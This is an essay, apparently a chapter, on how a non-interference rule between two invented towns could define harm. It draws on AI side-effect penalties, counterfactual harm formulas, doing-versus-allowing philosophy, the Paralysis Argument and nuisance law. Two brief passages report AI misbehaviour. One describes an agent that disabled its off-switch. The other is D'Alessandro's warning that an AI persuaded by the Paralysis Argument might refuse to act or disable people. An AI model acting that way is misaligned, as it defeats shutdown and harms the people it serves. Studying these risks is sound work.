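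Krakovna and colleagues also noticed that doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline. If a robot driving along a winding road did nothing, the car would crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seat doesn't count as harm, so the robot has no reason to avoid spilling it. They suggested following the road as a better baseline but found it hard to define one that would suit every task. The same problem arises if Ridge's engineers operate a sluice gate that keeps the river out of Vale. Without them Vale would flood, so against a do-nothing baseline, even a gatekeeper who carelessly flooded half the orchards would count as helping Vale. Most people would compare him with a competent gatekeeper, and this comparison depends on what Vale can rightly expect of him.

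Choosing how to measure deviation also requires judgment. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, the average amount by which an action reduces the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world. This measure weights every state equally. They pointed out that people value some states much more than others and suggested learning the weights from human feedback.

Turner and colleagues measured deviation by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

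Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

- a is the action, taken in state s, and ∅ is doing nothing.
- Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i from then on.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so the agent will probably leave the vase intact, even if nobody mentioned it. In one test, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because avoiding shutdown would leave the agent more able to achieve other goals. The simplest version still disabled its off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead and shutdown was two steps away.

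Turner and colleagues observed that each baseline rests on an assumption about the world. Using the starting state as the baseline, for example, assumes that the world was well arranged when the agent arrived. That is often true of a tidy room, but a rule between communities that uses this baseline favours whichever ones were doing well when the rule came into force.

Later work has mostly refined the other parts of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, for much the same reasons. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces Turner's fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during use, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But the penalty still measures distance from a chosen baseline action, and someone has to specify which outcomes are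 undesirable. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects more basically that the options Turner's method preserves belong to the agent. An enforcer using it would protect Vale's orchards only to the extent that losing them changed what the enforcer could do.

These penalties have also been hard to use outside small simulated rooms. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that the penalties require the agent to observe the state of its surroundings, which an advanced agent in an open-ended environment cannot fully do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that, for agents built on language models, researchers have mostly looked for side effects when testing a finished system, for example by having a second model imitate its tools so that the test cannot cause real damage.

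*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lets a contract set the baseline by specifying what counts as doing nothing. The contract also lists the outside things that matter, such as ledgers, databases and legal commitments. An action has a side effect if it changes one of these, compared with doing nothing, in a way the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse. This works well for parties who sign, but a contract between Ridge and its insurer gives Vale no reason to accept the baseline.

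### Formulas for harm

Penalties for side effects treat all change as suspect. A second group of researchers tried to define harm itself, starting from the counterfactual account. For the simplest cases, where one action has one outcome, Richens and colleagues defined the harm done by an action as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

- a is the action, x the circumstances and y the outcome.
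- ā is the default action, with which we compare a.
- y* is an outcome the default action might have had, and the sum runs over all of these.
- P is the probability of y*, given what actually happened.
- U is how good an outcome is for the person affected.

The max term counts harm only when the person would have done better under the default. Suppose we measure Vale's utility in tonnes of fruit. If the default is that Ridge builds no kiln, the harm is 1,050 − 1,010 = 40. If the default is that Ridge fires its kiln as usual, the harm is zero. If a third town is waiting to build, the harm is also zero under the first default, unless we exclude the path through that town.

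Richens and colleagues wanted to distinguish between treatments that have the same success rate but cause different amounts of harm. In their example, half the patients with a disease die without treatment. The first treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover by themselves. The second cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 of every 100 patients survive. But everyone who dies after the first treatment would have died anyway, while about 10 of the 20 killed by the second would have recovered without it. Measured against no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Richens and colleagues then multiply the harm by a chosen weight and subtract the result from the utility, so that a decision-maker can prefer the first treatment.

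Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to whoever applies their formula, and their examples show that this choice can determine whether someone did harm. If a patient dies after a passing stranger fails to treat him, the default is no treatment and the stranger did no harm. But if a doctor fails to give treatment that his guidelines required, the default is treatment, so he did harm. The two cases differ in what the patient could demand from each person.

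Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead, which is a level of well-being rather than an action. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for that person than the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

An action strictly harms a person if it leaves them worse off than the default and the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse. Ridge's kiln meets the second condition, since Vale would have had 1,050 tonnes without it. Whether it meets the first depends on the default. Ridge harmed Vale if the default is 1,050 tonnes, but not if it is last year's 1,000, because Vale still has more than that.

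To choose a default, Beckers and colleagues consider what people are entitled to expect. A diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, whose income depends on tips, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one. They accept that reasonable people will choose different defaults, and regard this as a strength because the choice of default shows exactly where people disagree. This is useful when, for example, a family and a hospital argue over whether a missed tumour harmed a patient, and they can see that they differ about the standard of care and not about the scan. But an enforcer has to give a verdict, which takes more than knowing where people disagree.

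The verdict also depends on which alternatives we consider. In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him more severely. The manufacturer counts only those two options, so it can say that the car did not strictly harm him. Bob says that the car should have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. If he is right and we add that option, the car strictly harmed him. Ridge might likewise compare its kiln only with an older, dirtier design, while Vale asks about a kiln with a filter. With a filter, the harvest might have been 1,045 tonnes. In that case, Vale lost 35 tonnes because the kiln had no filter and 5 because there was a kiln at all.

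### Harm that no trial can measure

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a system to make a series of decisions and penalize it for the harm rate, the proportion of people who do worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. The designer specifies the reference action in advance or takes it from an existing policy. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total score, 30, but half the outcomes are worse than medication would have produced. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

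Even with the reference fixed, data do not reveal the harm rate, because nobody receives both treatments. A trial can show that patients do better on average after surgery, but not how many of them would have done better on medication. Li and colleagues fill the gap by assuming a correlation, ρ, between how a patient does under one treatment and how the same patient would do under the other. To take an invented case, let surgery raise the average score by 1 point, and let scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under either treatment. Their formula then becomes

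Harm rate = Φ(−1 / √(2 − 2ρ)),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If ρ is 0, surgery harms 24 per cent of patients. If ρ is 0.9, it harms about 1 per cent. Since the same trial results fit both, Li and colleagues advise trying a range of values.

This matters for Vale if the rule protects individual growers. Experiments could show that dust reduced the total harvest by 40 tonnes, but some growers may have lost more than their share and others may have gained, for instance if the dust killed pests. If the rule protects Vale as a whole, the total is enough to establish harm.

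Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found that the choice of baseline can make a ranking go round in a circle. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis and number the outcomes from 1, the worst, to 6, the best:

| Treatment | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | One sixth of patients die (1); five sixths still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); half recover with side effects (5) |
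| Weak antibiotics | Five sixths develop less resistant tuberculosis (3); one sixth recover without side effects (6) |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics are at least as likely to help a patient as to harm her. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that always used its current treatment as the baseline could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, because each switch is at least as likely to help as to harm, even though it would have rejected weak antibiotics at the start. A non-interference rule that reset its baseline every year would carry the same risk.

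Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility, which never ranks treatments in a circle. If we use each outcome's number as its utility, all three treatments average 3.5, so nobody has a reason to switch. But this values the step from death to extensively resistant tuberculosis no more than the step from recovery with nausea to recovery without it. Different utilities can change the ranking, so the ranking depends on a value judgment.

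*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two baselines to distinguish an AI system that breaks a vase from one that causes a catastrophe. The first is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system, and anything below it is detrimental. The second, called orthogonal value, is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which the state of the world is random at every moment. The further the outcome falls from the first baseline towards the second, the more catastrophic it is. In effect, this measures how much the system has undone of what people have built up.

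For Vale, the first figure might be 1,050 tonnes and the second perhaps 50, the wild fruit that would grow if nobody had ever planted an orchard. The dust would then have reduced the 1,000 tonnes that Vale's work added by 40, or 4 per cent. This usefully distinguishes a dusty season from the ruin of a valley. But Marklund and colleagues score every outcome by the preferences of the system's designer. If the designer came from Ridge and cared mainly about tiles, the same kiln might not count as detrimental.

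### What the two communities can agree on

Once someone has fully described an alternative, such as a year with no kiln, a kiln with a filter, or the third town's kiln, what the harvest would be under it is a question of cause and effect. For individual growers, though, the answer will rest partly on assumptions that no experiment can test. Who was using the hill in any given year is also a question of fact.

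Vale and Ridge can each measure their loss against a world in which they already have what they are claiming. The comparison with no kiln seems the most natural because Vale is the one complaining. But if the kiln closed, Ridge could compare its position with a year of normal firing and say that the enforcer had cost it 60,000 crowns. Vale would answer that Ridge never had a right to that money.

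Rothbard wanted a rule simple enough for courts to apply, but he acknowledged that a ban on interfering with someone's property implies that the property is justly his, so no such ban can be free of values. Last year's harvest is easy to measure, but using it as the baseline is also a value judgment, because it means Vale has no claim to the benefit of a good summer.

An enforcer could act on some cases without choosing a baseline. If men from Ridge crossed the border at night and cut down Vale's orchards, Vale would be worse off than last year and than if the men had stayed at home. Its people might go hungry, and no tradition of prior use would give Ridge a right to do it. The kiln case does require a choice, because Vale has more fruit than last year but less than it would have had without the kiln.

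## Separating doing harm from allowing it

Once Ridge and Vale have a baseline, they can agree on how much fruit Vale lost. They may still disagree about whether Ridge did the damage or only let it happen. The distinction matters because a non-interference rule mainly restricts what people do. It forbids Ridge from ruining Vale's orchards, but it doesn't usually require Ridge to save them from a frost.

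Suppose, for now, that the dust comes from a third town's kiln. A canvas screen on the hill stops it from blowing across Ridge's land into Vale, and Vale picks 1,050 tonnes of fruit a year. One spring, Ridge takes the screen down, and Vale picks 1,010 tonnes. In another version, Ridge leaves the screen standing but stops patching it. The canvas rots, and Vale again picks 1,010 tonnes. In both cases, Vale would have had 40 tonnes more if Ridge had acted differently, so a counterfactual definition of harm doesn't distinguish taking the screen down from letting it rot.

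The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Consequentialists reject it, and a blog essay, *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, objects that the distinction does not matter in the right way to the people who might suffer the harm. Vale's growers, for example, lose the same fruit in both stories. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended the doctrine by appealing to what it takes for something to be yours. If other people may injure a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he has no real say over his body, and it seems to belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn had shown only that some rights must take priority, not that these should be rights against interference. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Woollard (2024) points out that we can't tell whether the distinction matters until we know what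 it is.

### Four tests

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot held that people do harm when they start the sequence of events that leads to it or keep that sequence going. They allow harm when they fail to stop the sequence or when they remove a barrier that would have stopped it. On this view, Ridge only allowed the loss, even when it took the screen down, because the third town set the dust in motion.

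Jeff McMahan's example of a burning building makes it hard to accept Foot's view that removing a barrier to harm merely allows the harm. A firefighter sets up a net beneath someone who has jumped, then leaves to do other work. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away, and the jumper dies. The enemy only removed a barrier, but he seems to have killed the jumper. Samuel Rickless, who shares Foot's view, thinks the enemy's malice misleads us, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five other people would merely have allowed a death. He may be right about the passer-by, but Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier, and nobody thinks a gunman merely allows his victim to die.

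Quinn looked instead at a person's most direct contribution to the harm. If that contribution is an action, the person's agency is positive and he does the harm. If it is a failure to act, his agency is negative and he allows the harm. On this test, Ridge does harm by taking the screen down and allows harm by letting it rot.

Another of McMahan's cases is hard to classify. A man has given his accountant full control of his money. Because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to save people in a poor village, and the man phones to stop him. Phoning is an action, but the man seems only to have declined to help. Ridge could be in the same position. If it pays a contractor by standing order to patch the screen, it has to act to end the repairs, but if it has to renew the contract every year, it can end them by doing nothing. It is hard to believe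 that this difference determines whether Ridge harms Vale.

Quinn also thought that people can do harm without acting, if they let an object cause it because what the object is doing serves their purpose. Suppose you are on a train that is about to run over someone on the track. If you could stop the train but let it run because you want to reach your destination, in Quinn's view you kill that person. You don't kill them if you had another reason for not stopping the train and wouldn't have minded if someone else had stopped it. An enforcer using this test would sometimes need to know people's motives as well as their movements.

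Under Jonathan Bennett's test, a person did harm if most of the things they could have done at the time would have avoided it, and allowed harm if most would have led to it. Ridge's workers did harm by taking down the screen that spring morning, because nearly anything they could have done would have left it standing. They allowed harm by not patching the holes in the canvas, because nearly anything they could have done would have left the holes there. The test seems neutral because it doesn't refer to owners or rights.

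Bennett's test counts people as doing harm if most of the other ways they could have moved would have avoided it. This has a counterintuitive result when the harm depends on someone keeping still. In one example, Henry is in a sealed room where electrically charged dust is falling. If he stays motionless, the dust will settle on a tiny circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, but any movement will prevent this. Since almost anything else Henry could do would save Bill, the test implies that he does harm by lying still, while most people think he merely lets Bill die. Bennett replied that such cases are so rare that they mislead us, and that people can do harm by keeping still, as when someone falls across another person's chest and suffocates her by staying there.

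Another problem with Bennett's test is that a drafter who accepted his view of it would have a clear line but little reason to build a non-interference rule around it. Bennett thought that the number of ways to avoid a harm has no moral importance in itself. In his view, killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid, and when both are equally easy to avoid, there is no moral difference between them.

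Fiona Woollard asked which facts can form part of Foot's sequences. Facts about what is present, such as a boulder rolling downhill, are usually "substantial" and can form part of a sequence, while the absence of something is usually only a condition for it. A person does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from her behaviour to the victim. For Woollard, the absence of a barrier can also count as part of the chain if the barrier belongs to the victim. Ridge therefore does harm by removing the screen if it belongs to Vale, but merely allows harm if the screen is Ridge's own.

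Wild trees on the border would be a hard case for Woollard's test. Suppose nobody planted or owns them, but they stop the dust as well as canvas would. If Ridge felled them, somebody would have to decide whether Vale has a claim to the trees before an enforcer could apply the test. A book review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), also objects that her account seems unable to explain some clear cases of doing harm.

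### Whose screen it is

On McMahan's account of removed barriers, withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and it either needs that person's continued support or is not yet working. This explains why the man may phone his accountant but the enemy may not pull away the firefighter's net.

Applied to a screen that is already keeping dust off Vale, the tests give these results:

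| What Ridge does | Foot | Quinn and Bennett | McMahan | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes down a screen that Vale built and owns | Allows harm | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| Takes down its own screen, which needs patching every year | Allows harm | Does harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| Takes down its own screen, which needs no upkeep | Allows harm | Does harm | Does harm | Allows harm |
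| Stops patching its own screen | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |

Foot's test gives a poor result in the top row. If men from Ridge pulled down Vale's screen at night, Ridge would be responsible for the canvas but not for the fruit. Quinn's and Bennett's tests give a poor result in the second row. If Ridge put up a screen out of kindness, it could never take it down without doing harm, so Ridge would be wise not to build one.

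McMahan's and Woollard's tests give better answers in both rows because they take into account who built or owns the screen. Frances Kamm gives a reason this should matter. Someone we let die loses only life that he would have had with our help, and Vale likewise has the extra fruit only with the help of Ridge's screen. But McMahan's account may imply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that a hangman who owns the trapdoor of his gallows merely allows the prisoner to die when he opens it.

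A screen's ownership is not always clear. Ridge may have built it on Vale's land, or Vale may have paid for half the canvas. Vale may also have planted delicate trees because the screen had stood for thirty years. Timothy Hall argues that the rules against ordinary harm rest on rights that people have before any political arrangement, but that the rules about withdrawing resources do not. If he is right, Ridge and Vale cannot deduce from the idea of non-interference who may take down the screen, and they need a law of property first.

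### Who was supposed to mend it

Ownership doesn't settle the case in which the canvas rots. Suppose Ridge owns the screen and has promised Vale to patch it every spring, then stops. Most people would say that Ridge caused Vale to lose its fruit, but all four tests seem to imply that Ridge merely allowed the loss, because nobody from Ridge touched anything.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath discussed a similar case in 2005. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. It would have lived if Barry had watered it, which suggests that his failure caused its death. But it would also have lived if any of a million strangers had watered it, and we don't want to say that all their failures caused its death too. We seem forced to say either that omissions never cause anything or that far too many of them do. McGrath's solution is that an omission causes an outcome only if it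 would have been normal for someone to do what was left undone. Promises and people's roles help determine what is normal. On this view, Ridge's neglect is a cause of the loss partly because Ridge made a promise. Without a promise or some other duty, its neglect would be no more a cause than the inaction of any other town that had canvas and a ladder.

Experiments suggest that people talk about causes in much this way, even when both people involved have acted. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses an experiment by Knobe and Fraser about a university receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none to write down an important message.

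There would have been no problem if either Professor Smith or the assistant had left a pen. Each participant rated one statement, either that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for the professor, who had broken the rule, and 2.8 for the assistant, who had not. Hitchcock and Knobe found a similar pattern in a case about a machine that short-circuits when two wires touch its battery, though only one of the wires is supposed to touch it. This makes it less likely that people were simply using "caused" to assign blame, since people don't blame wires. Hitchcock and Knobe think we use the idea of a cause to pick out what would be most suitable to change.

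Norms may also affect the distinction between doing and allowing itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Cushman and colleagues in which people's moral views influenced whether they classified behaviour as doing or allowing. An enforcer therefore can't avoid a judgment about duty by asking witnesses who caused the loss. Someone who thinks neighbours should always look after a shared windbreak will say that Ridge did, and someone who thinks that nobody owes anything without a signed promise will say that the dust did. (Coase, who thought of harm as reciprocal, would add that there would be no loss if Vale had not grown fruit there.)

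The case changes again if the kiln belongs to Ridge, because by not patching the screen Ridge fails to stop damage that it started. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. Suppose you put poison in a teapot this morning, and someone will drink from it this afternoon unless you warn him. Jason Hanna noticed that this differs from merely allowing harm, because you should warn your victim even if you could save five strangers from drowning instead. It also differs from doing harm, because you may not drive over an innocent person to reach the teapot, even if five people are about to drink from it. In *Letting Climate Change*, Charlotte Unruh describes such cases as somewhere between doing harm and merely allowing it.

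For a working kiln, the drafters can avoid this puzzle by making whoever fires it answerable for the dust, with the screen as one way to comply. This is harder for a heap of ash that the grandparents of Ridge's residents left upwind of Vale. Nobody alive started that dust, so the drafters have to decide whether a community is answerable for what its earlier members did.

A test for distinguishing doing from allowing seems to work without an account of ownership or duty only if the drafters accept some very odd results. Foot's, Quinn's and Bennett's tests could all classify the removal of the screen without a title deed, but each produces a result for one of the screens that most people would reject. The drafters would do better to settle first who owns each barrier and who has to maintain it. The enforcer can look this up if Ridge and Vale have both signed a deed or a repair contract. Otherwise,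 the enforcer has to decide what neighbours owe each other, and Ridge and Vale may disagree about that.

### The Paralysis Argument

Even if everyone agreed on how to draw the line, a rule that treats doing harm as much worse than allowing it might forbid nearly everything. The strict rule had this problem because of trivial effects such as light and breath. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, are concerned with serious harms in the distant future. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

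1. Almost anything you do slightly changes the timing of other people's days. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes an egg, so driving to the supermarket may change who is born.
2. The people who are born as a result, and their descendants, will affect many others. Some people will die in accidents that would not have happened if you had stayed at home, and others will escape accidents that would have happened.
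3. If you drive, you help to make these things happen. If you sit motionless at home, you merely allow whatever happens instead.
4. You can't predict any of this, so you have no more reason to expect harm if you drive than if you stay at home. The same is true of benefits.
5. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons for conferring an equal benefit. But reasons for conferring a benefit are no stronger than reasons for letting someone receive it.
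6. The unpredictable effects therefore count against driving. Over many centuries they become so large that they outweigh anything you can foresee, such as having milk.
7. The same reasoning applies to almost everything else you might do, so you should do as little as possible.

An invented scoring system shows how steps 4 and 5 combine. Let each death you cause count for −2, each death you allow for −1, and each life saved for +1, whether you save it or let it be saved. Suppose driving to get milk and staying at home would each lead to 1,000 unpredictable deaths and 1,000 unpredictable rescues. Driving scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000 because you cause the deaths, while staying at home scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 because you only allow them. To make up the difference, the milk would have to be worth as much as saving a thousand lives.

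MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate step 5 with a thought experiment. You have a sealed box containing a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll less than the average, someone's life will be saved. Otherwise, someone will die. You get a dollar for rolling. Anyone who thinks we need much more reason to kill than to save should leave the box alone. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that everyday life is very similar to rolling the dice.

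Nye (2014) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Chaos and Constraints* by considering butterfly effects, the large and unpredictable results of tiny changes in the weather. He argued that even a hermit who only tends a garden will probably set off some disaster, so a strong rule against doing harm would require us to waste away or kill ourselves. Nye, MacAskill and Mogensen all treat this conclusion as an objection to such rules, not as advice.

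### Ways out of paralysis

James Lenman's work suggests that we can usually ignore effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee, but it is hard to say what "foresee" means. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that it can't be defined by a fixed probability threshold. If pressing a button has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person, you might be allowed to press it, but you should reconsider if you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million.

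In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) adds that an effect can be foreseeable in some ways but not others. Someone who pours a chemical into a well may know that it will one day poison people without knowing whom or when. If a rule excluded such harm, Ridge could bury slow poison beside Vale's springs. But including it would mean also counting the distant effects of driving, since we know that some of those will be harmful too.

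Quinn suggests that harm should count differently when someone else's wrongful agency causes it more directly. This would exempt most of the car crashes and murders in the argument. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of an arms dealer who could sell weapons to a dictator. The dictator would use them to murder civilians, and would buy them from somebody else if the dealer refused. Selling them still seems wrong. If an agent never counted as doing harm that came about through other people's choices, the rule would allow Ridge to sell explosives to a gang that had announced a plan to blow up Vale's dam.

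A commenter on the forum essay *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* proposes a narrower exemption, under which an action causes an event only if it makes events of that kind more likely. Carbon emissions would count as a cause of floods because they make floods more likely, but the commenter's mother's schoolteacher did not cause the commenter's birth, even if the birth depended on something the teacher did. This would exempt ordinary drivers but not the seller of explosives. But the enforcer would need to know how broadly to describe each event, since a trip to the supermarket does not make murder in general more likely but does make one particular murder possible.

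The essay expresses doubt that the usual asymmetry between harm and benefit is strong enough for the argument. Most lives contain a great deal of good, so the benefits of changing who is born might far outweigh the harms. In the scoring system above, if there were 3,000 rescues instead of 1,000, driving would score 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000, which might be enough to permit it. But staying at home would score 2,000, so the reason for preferring it is as strong as before. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument also says that there is nothing to gain from causing benefits instead of allowing them. An enforcer who relied on the essay's reply would also have to estimate the good and bad in whole lives, including those of people not yet born, which is the kind of judgment Ridge and Vale hoped to avoid.

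A defender of non-interference may instead appeal to freedom. Following Woollard, Unruh argues that if we were never allowed to risk harming anyone, other people's needs would determine how we could use our bodies and belongings. We may therefore cook and drive despite a small chance of explosions and crashes. This argument is sensible for ordinary risks, but Unruh admits that it does not answer the Paralysis Argument, in which some grave harm is almost certain. If the rule permitted near-certain deaths to protect the agent's freedom, Ridge could try to use the same permission for its kiln.

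Unruh's own solution is to look at the risk to each person before anyone acts. Suppose a rock is lying on the rail of a motorway bridge and will probably fall. Ann replaces it with an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills a driver, Ann will have done harm, and the driver might have survived if she had left the old rock there. But she did not raise any driver's risk. By contrast, putting a rock on an empty rail exposes drivers to a new danger.

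Driving to the supermarket is like replacing the rock. As far as anyone can tell, the trip is as likely to save somebody born two hundred years from now as to kill them. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh therefore explores the view that when an action raises nobody's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. This seems the best of the replies, because it permits the drive but not a kiln whose dust makes particular people in Vale more likely to fall ill.

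A strict believer in boundaries would still object to this approach. Suppose a bare hillside has always blown dust onto Vale, and Ridge covers the hillside with turf and builds a kiln that sends over the same amount. Nobody in Vale faces a greater risk than before, so the special reason against doing harm disappears, even though Ridge now produces the dust. The enforcer also has to choose a baseline for the risk, because another day of firing an old kiln raises nobody's risk compared with yesterday.

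MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar reply, that an action is justifiable if it makes nobody worse off in expectation and somebody better off. They imagine a community buying an ambulance with an AI that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more people on board. The ambulance might make everyone safer, but MacAskill and Mogensen think using it would be wrong. Some will disagree, since all the residents might want it in service. But an enforcer who permitted it would accept that people may sometimes kill one person to save several, as long as nobody knows in advance who the one will be.

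MacAskill and Mogensen suggest escaping paralysis by working to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The hoped-for benefits would be large enough to compare with the distant harms. They accept that this would be extremely demanding, because only actions directed at that goal would clearly be permitted. It would also defeat the purpose of a non-interference rule, which is to let people in Ridge make tiles and people in Vale grow fruit without having to justify either to future generations. The forum essay argues that this approach would not even escape paralysis, because anything that makes a long human future more likely will also lead to a vast number of harms.

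An AI enforcer might act on the Paralysis Argument where people would not. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, thinks Unruh's reply is correct but warns that we can't rely on an AI to let common sense overrule its principles. An AI that accepted the argument might refuse to act, or it might try to minimize all the harm it would ever do. In that second case, if it expected people to use it for projects that would bring vast numbers of new beings into existence, it could decide to disable those people first.

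## Setting a threshold for trivial effects and small risks

Ridge affects Vale whenever it fires the kiln, but also whenever somebody in Ridge burns a heap of leaves. Hardly anyone would want the enforcer to hear a case about the leaves. The legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex* means that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A de minimis threshold is the size or probability below which a rule ignores a cross-boundary effect. Ideally, the enforcer could apply the threshold without deciding how much anyone's orchards or kilns are worth.

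### What people can see, smell or touch

Rothbard proposed a threshold that seems to need no such decision. Under his rule, if people can see, smell or touch the pollution that reaches them, it is an invasion, and a court should stop it even if it has done no damage, unless the polluter was there first. Pollution that the senses cannot detect is lawful until someone proves beyond a reasonable doubt that it has harmed them.

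Rothbard used radio waves to explain this line. They cross everybody's land without permission, and instruments can detect them, but a ban on them would end broadcasting. He concluded that a crossing invades property only if it interferes with the owner's use or enjoyment, and that something nobody can perceive doesn't interfere unless it does harm. He said the same about low-level radiation, which every human body gives off, so everyone would violate a ban on it. Under this test, Friedman's single photons aren't invasions either, but the result is less clear for a lamp that the neighbours can see.

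Suppose Ridge's bakery sends the smell of fresh bread into Vale, and its glazing shed releases a colourless, odourless gas. The smell harms nobody, but the gas slowly damages people's lungs. Under Rothbard's rule, a court should stop the smell at once, but the shed may carry on until a victim proves his case.

That may never happen. Rothbard demanded strict proof that one particular person harmed another, and he did not accept statistics as proof. He wrote that a higher rate of lung cancer among smokers does not in itself establish that smoking causes it, since many smokers never get the disease and many sufferers never smoked. Suppose that a lung disease used to strike 10 of Vale's 10,000 people a year and strikes 20 now that the shed is open. Even if everyone agrees that the gas causes ten cases a year, nobody can tell which ten. If the gas has made the disease *r* times as common, and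 nothing distinguishes one patient from another, the probability that it caused a given case is

(r − 1) / r.

The probability that the gas caused a given patient's disease is one half when the gas has doubled the number of cases, and nine tenths when it has made the disease ten times as common. If "beyond a reasonable doubt" means 95 per cent, the gas could make the disease nineteen times as common and still no patient could win. Rothbard knew that his standard was demanding. When another writer complained that victims of pollution could almost never prove which emitter had harmed them, he replied that, if so, "we must assent uncomplainingly".

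He reasoned that an unsure court should let an aggressor go rather than use force against an innocent person. Many people think this about criminal trials. In the gas case, though, this rule makes Vale's people bear all the health risk when the court is unsure, and they could reasonably prefer a court that sometimes closed a harmless shed. The standard of proof thus depends on a judgment about which mistakes are worse.

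The sensory half of the rule also forbids a great deal. People can feel the yearly itch from Sobel's imaginary pollutant, so the rule would probably forbid both the pollutant and driving. Rothbard made an exception for noise because he thought nobody has a right to live as if in a soundproof room. He would forbid only "excessive" noise, and he admitted the word is vague. He refused to extend the exception to smoke and smells, but it is hard to see why someone who moves to a town should expect its noise but not the smell of its bakeries.

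### What neighbours ordinarily put up with

Rothbard borrowed the courts' treatment of noise here, which comes from the law of nuisance. The older wrong of trespass has no minimum level of harm. In *Jefferson Meets Coase*, Claeys (2007) points out that at common law a person trespasses by directly entering someone's land, even if he damages nothing. Smoke, smells and noise usually fall under nuisance instead, which requires the neighbour to show more than that something crossed the boundary.

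Mack drew on *Bamford v Turnley* (1862) in arguing for elbow room. In that case, a landowner burned bricks on his own land, and the smoke and smell troubled his neighbour. One of the judges, Baron Bramwell, held that people may do what the common and ordinary use of land and houses requires, if they do it with proper regard for their neighbours. His examples included burning weeds, emptying cesspools and making noise during repairs. He called this a rule of "give and take, live and let live", under which each owner puts up with small nuisances from others and causes similar ones himself. The rule did not cover brick-burning, and the neighbour won.

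This works rather well for Ridge and Vale. Vale's growers burn their prunings every winter and Ridge's households burn leaves every autumn, so each gets some smoke from the other and benefits from being free to make its own. They can agree to ignore both fires without deciding whether growing fruit is better than making tiles. But Vale has no kiln, so it gets nothing in return for tolerating the smoke from Ridge's.

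Why should small victims lose their claims at all? Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, took up this question in *Nuisance Law* (1979). Corrective justice, the principle that someone who wrongs another must repair the damage, seems to give the neighbour a claim over every weed fire. Epstein thought that the law overrides this claim for utilitarian reasons, and he described the conditions that make it sensible to do so:

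- Claims about such crossings would be expensive to settle in court.
- The people affected could not cheaply bargain over them.
- The right that each person gives up is worth little to him.
- Everyone gives up much the same right, so each person's freedom to bother the others compensates him for being bothered.

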